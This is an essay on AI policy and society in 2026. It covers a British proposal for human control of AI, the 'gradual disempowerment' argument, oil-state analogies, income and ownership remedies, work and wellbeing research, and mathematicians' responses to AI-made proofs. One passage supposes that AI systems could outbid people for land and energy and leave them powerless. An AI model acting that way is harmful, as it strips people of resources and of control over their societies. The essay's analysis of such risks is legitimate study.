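On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human direction. Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

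- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham makes two arguments. The first, about outcomes, is that uncontrolled AI would be dangerous. The second, about self-government, is that elected governments should shape AI's future, which would still apply even if AI became safe.

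The proposal concerns control over AI systems and doesn't list decisions that a person must make. "Stepping in" could mean approving every serious action, or holding an emergency switch, like the observer in Feng's five roles, while AI decides everything else. A government could accept the principle and still automate its courts. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

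The first guardrail may also be impossible to guarantee at present. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. Bainbridge advised against building reactors that nobody could make safe enough, but none of the four guardrails limits what companies may build.

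## The debate in 2026: power and purpose when human labour is not needed

Restrepo observes at the end of *We Won't be Missed* that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but not if they did so after AGI. People might still have jobs, and might even earn more than they do now, but living standards would hardly depend on whether they worked. People could lose power, because a threat to stop working would no longer worry anyone. They could also lose a sense of purpose. Restrepo writes that work has let people feel that they would be missed, and it is doubtful that a monthly payment could do the same.

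### How people could lose influence without a revolt by AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever seized power. People shape institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but they also do so without trying, because institutions need their work. A government gets most of its revenue from people who earn and spend, so it gains from keeping them healthy and educated. It also needs officials to carry out its orders and soldiers to defend it, and both can refuse, so even a dictator has to keep the secret police content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may protect people more than elections do, and that we overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

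AI could remove much of governments' dependence on their citizens. Suppose a government spends £10,000 training someone, which raises their lifetime earnings by £40,000. At a 30% tax rate, it gets back £12,000. If AI does most of the work and the same training raises earnings by only £5,000, it gets back £1,500. A government that cared only about its budget would pay for the training in the first case but not in the second. Governments also depend on soldiers, who have sometimes refused to fire on protesters. Armed drones would fire when ordered, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began.

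Each of these changes makes the others more likely. Companies that replace their workers grow richer and can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Governments that depend on those companies for revenue have less reason to resist. AI systems write more of the news and entertainment and serve as friends and advisers, so whoever controls them gains influence over what voters want. Firms and families may also stop paying for training in work they expect AI to take over, which would make people less useful before AI can do the work.

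This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Firms replace people with AI because their rivals do, as Gwern predicted, and governments do so to keep up with other countries. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are rich but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, the owners of AI, or AI systems themselves, outbid people for land and energy, and governments have no reason to help those who can't afford food.

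The individual incentives are real, and some are already visible. But nobody has measured how strong they are compared with everything else that influences a government. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking things such as the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes and how complicated laws become. They also admit that nobody has a convincing plan to stop the process.

### What oil states suggest

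Some governments already rely on revenue that depends little on their citizens' work. Most of these governments, which political scientists call rentier states, sell oil or gas. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that rulers who don't need taxpayers can buy the loyalty of the army and a small elite, and gain no extra revenue by building schools. If taxes on AI companies came to pay for most public spending, many more governments would be in this position.

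However, oil states treat their people very differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each was ruled throughout by an autocrat who had taken power in the 1970s. Yet from 1971 to 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that such differences arise largely because rulers share the money widely only if they face a serious threat of revolt. AI might weaken this incentive by making revolts much easier to prevent.

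Norway is a more hopeful example. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per resident, and its citizens have kept firm control of their government. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. The economists Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but strong democracies did not.

Norway's example gives today's rich democracies only limited grounds for hope, because the Norwegian state still depends on its citizens. Only about 30% of its revenue comes from oil, so it relies on taxpayers for much of the rest, and it needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in the army. No democracy has yet had to survive without needing its citizens' taxes or work. Most are a long way from that point. In 2022 taxes on companies supplied only 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD,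 a group of mostly rich countries.

### Why people might keep their power

People can have influence without working. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend more on them than on almost any other group, partly because so many of them vote. Shareholders receive dividends even if they have never had a job. If votes and property protect these groups, they might also protect everyone else when human labour is not needed.

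But pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners. Those workers also staff the courts and police forces that enforce pension and property rights. If machines enforced those rights, everyone's rights would depend on who controlled the machines. So the example shows that a society can treat some people well without needing their labour, but not that it would treat everyone well if it needed no human labour at all.

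People may also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition, which is rare in history. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, much as customers who fear that a sound bank will fail can ruin it by rushing to withdraw their money. Jedlička therefore thinks the greatest upheaval could come before AI can replace people.

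This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly. But it doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and a country that slowed its use of AI might fall behind one that didn't. A general strike is also a powerful threat only while the economy needs workers, so people are in a better position to secure their rights now than they will be after AGI.

AI might also strengthen citizens. Someone who could never read a 900-page planning law could have an agent read it overnight and draft an objection. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests and can keep up with other AI systems. How much this helps depends on who supplies the delegates and how much computing power the delegates have. A tenant's £10-a-month agent may not match the agents a property company can afford.

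### What role each remedy leaves people

Proposals to protect people differ in the role they would give them.

| Remedy | People's role | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Income payments | Recipients | Governments that keep paying |
| Shares in compute | Owners | Courts that protect ownership, and owners who don't sell |
| Steering technology | Workers | AI that still needs people, or laws that limit its use |

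Income payments are the simplest option. Restrepo mentions a universal income as one way to spread the gains once most income goes to the owners of compute. Suppose AI companies earn £500 billion a year in a country of 50 million people. A 20% tax would fund a yearly payment of £2,000 per person. If the companies' income grew tenfold, the same tax would fund £20,000 each. If the payment stayed at £2,000 instead, its total cost would fall from 20% of the companies' income to 2%. People who relied on it might then be outbid by data centre operators for land and energy, even if most goods were cheap.

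Kulveit and colleagues have a deeper worry about payments, which is that people would rely on the government for their income. Governments that rely on taxpayers have to listen to them, but a government that provides people's income could reward its supporters or threaten its critics. Payments meant to replace lost wages might therefore make it harder for people to regain political power they had lost.

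Restrepo also suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. Owners have a stronger legal claim than recipients. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, has warned that 40% of Americans have no meaningful stake in capital markets (Lichtenberg, 2026, *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*). Without some change, those people would miss most of the gains.

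Past attempts to spread ownership have had problems. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. A public fund that nobody can sell avoids this, but politicians can still change what it pays. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help balance the budget.

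Governments could instead steer technology so that the economy continues to need people, for example by taxing automation or paying for tools that help workers. People would keep their wages and their bargaining power. But the cost of steering rises as AI improves, as it did in Korinek and Suh's simulation of a government that slows automation. Kulveit and colleagues similarly regard rules that require human oversight as mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs, the more companies gain by getting around it.

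People can also keep their jobs without being needed. Suppose a law made an insurer employ claims handlers whose work an AI agent could take over overnight. The handlers would have an income and a routine, but a strike would barely affect the insurer. Work gives people power only when machines can't quickly take it over. If such work runs out, ownership probably protects people better than payments do, although both rely on a government that citizens can still dismiss.

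### Why Keynes's 15-hour week never came

Even if people kept their income and their votes, they would have to find something to do. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off and would need to work only about 15 hours a week. He feared that many would find the free time hard to bear, because people had spent their whole history struggling to make a living.

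He was right about income in both Britain and the United States, but a full-time job still takes roughly 35 to 40 hours a week. People kept finding new things to buy. They also wanted some things that growth can't give everyone, such as a house in the best street. And as pay rose, people gave up more income for each hour they took off, £30 instead of £5 for someone whose hourly pay had risen by that much.

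People did gain free time, much of it through longer education and retirement. Someone who works 40 hours a week, 46 weeks a year, for 40 years and lives to 80 works an average of about 18 hours a week over their whole life, which is close to the 15 hours Keynes predicted.

Keynes's mistake about the working week is weak evidence about life after AGI. For most of the century since 1930, employers needed people and paid them more and more for their time. If wages stop rising along with output, or fall, an hour off costs people little in lost pay compared with everything else they have. They may also have no choice about how much they work.

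### Danaher and Bostrom on life without needed work

The philosopher John Danaher would welcome the end of most work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argued that work is bad for many people and getting worse. He wrote that employers have great power over their staff, pay is unfair, jobs are insecure, and work takes over the rest of life. Changing jobs rarely solves these problems, he argued, because competition creates them across the economy.

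Danaher did worry about what automation would do outside work. If machines also make the scientific discoveries and solve the social problems, people's efforts no longer connect with what matters most. His answer was a life built around games, broadly understood to include crafts and other skilled pursuits. He drew on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but that would defeat the point. Chess players already live a little like this, studying for years even though a phone can beat them.

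If critics object that games are trivial compared with curing a disease, Danaher could reply that most jobs don't cure diseases either, and that games can require courage, patience and cooperation. This reply is persuasive for a claims handler who dislikes the job, but less so for a nurse who loves nursing. His case also assumes that people have a secure income, which many who lose their jobs may not.

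In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considered a more extreme future in which technology could make most effort outside work unnecessary too. If a pill keeps people fit, they have no practical reason to exercise. If a machine can teach children better than their parents can, reading to them at bedtime loses one of its purposes. Danaher's golfer has the same problem in a milder form, because a drug or an implant might provide the skill without the practice.

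Bostrom thought a good deal would still be worthwhile. People could enjoy intense pleasure and rich experiences, such as beauty and understanding. They could do things for their own sake and set themselves goals that rule out shortcuts. They could also take part in traditions and relationships in which it matters who does something, such as keeping a promise to visit a friend in person. Even a more capable machine can't replace a person in such activities, though some of them depend on other people continuing to care who does what.

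### Evidence on work and wellbeing

Research on unemployment seems to count against Danaher. After the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, Marie Jahoda and other researchers found that the unemployed villagers did less with their free time, even though they had more of it. They borrowed about half as many library books as before, although the library had stopped charging. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) found that unemployment reduced German men's satisfaction with life by much more than the loss of income could explain. Jahoda's explanation was that a job provides a timetable, company, status and a shared purpose as well as an income.

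But unemployed people live in a society that expects them to work. Andrew Clark (2003) found that unemployment hurt British people less when more of those around them were also out of work. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues (2014) found that Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement became more satisfied with their lives, even though their daily lives hardly changed. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from failing to do what others expect, and those expectations might disappear if few people had jobs.

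Retirement may be only a partial guide to life without work. Nobody blames pensioners for not working, but they can look back on a career and feel they have earned their rest. A 25-year-old who had never worked and never expected to might feel differently. The effects of retirement also vary, and people who choose when to retire generally do better than those forced out by illness or redundancy.

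Experiments with cash payments test what happens when people get an income without having to work for it. In 2017 and 2018 Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month with no conditions. They worked slightly more than a comparison group and reported being more satisfied with life, though fewer than a third of them answered the survey. In an American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their mental health improved in the first year but not after that. Both payments were temporary, so the recipients knew they would need work later, and almost everyone around them still worked.

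People may not need much work to get the benefits Jahoda described. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) found that unemployed people in Britain had better mental health after taking a job of up to eight hours a week, and that longer hours brought no further gain. If so, sharing out the remaining work could help even if each person had little of it. But employers needed those jobs done, and the result might not hold for jobs that exist only to keep people occupied.

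None of this research can show how people would feel if the whole economy did not need their work. It does suggest that poverty and shame account for much of the unhappiness of unemployment, and governments can address both. People also feel needed by family and friends, who would miss them whatever happened to the economy.

### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematicians are among the first professionals to see AI do the part of their work they most admired. In early September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. Hong Ji-hee (2026) reported in the Korean news site iNews24 that thousands of agents worked on it together for 88 hours.

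On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, responded with a declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem almost always brought new ideas, which mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies will produce answers too fast for anyone to do this. By mid-September, more than 7,000 people had signed the declaration, according to *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), on the website Proofs and Prompts.

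If the goal is understanding, a student can still learn why a theorem is true, whether a person or AI proved it, and may have more to learn than ever. But the declaration reflects the views of only some mathematicians. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, writes that many, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that. They lose much more when a machine solves a problem first. Gowers did learn a lot as a boy from a failed attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which was then unsolved. A child could learn in the same way from a problem that AI has solved, but it is harder to say whether the child would try as eagerly.

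Some mathematicians argue that human understanding will also remain useful. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, says that people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't simply ask for answers. This argument is strong as long as people ask the questions, but it would weaken if AI became better at choosing them. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists that the meaning of understanding has changed before. Some human proofs are already too long for one person to absorb, and groups of mathematicians could study AI's proofs in the same way.

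Mathematicians also disagree about who should get the credit. In June the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) stated that credit and responsibility should go only to humans. Yet OpenAI had already listed itself as the sole author of a paper on a well-known geometry problem. According to *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI explained that the whole company had achieved the result. Most publishers don't allow AI tools to be authors, because a tool can't take responsibility for a paper.

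A company can take responsibility for a proof by correcting its mistakes, but that doesn't settle whose ideas the proof used. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, accused OpenAI of copying an approach to the Navier–Stokes problem that he and others had developed over months. OpenAI denied having had access to their work. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* describes the Leiden rule as a political position, and notes that several mathematicians refused to sign because they think an AI system could deserve to be an author. The rule protects human status, but perhaps not for long, because if people put their names on proofs they didn't find, a name on a paper will stop earning much admiration.

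Some of those involved admit that status and jobs are part of the dispute. Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, expects AI to bring enormous benefits to economics, but finds it unpleasant that people may no longer need to carry economic ideas in their heads, since his own standing depends on them. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász says in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that colleagues often confuse fears for their jobs with the purpose of research. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but not to leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

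But that ability costs money. Universities pay mathematicians partly because their work has proved useful, and a government that could get useful theorems from AI might stop paying. Mathematicians would then have to persuade the public to support them for other reasons, as musicians do, or do mathematics in their spare time. Gowers has already seen a question he works on lose its practical value. His group at Cambridge was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it, and AI now proves them without those insights. He still thinks the human process is worth understanding.
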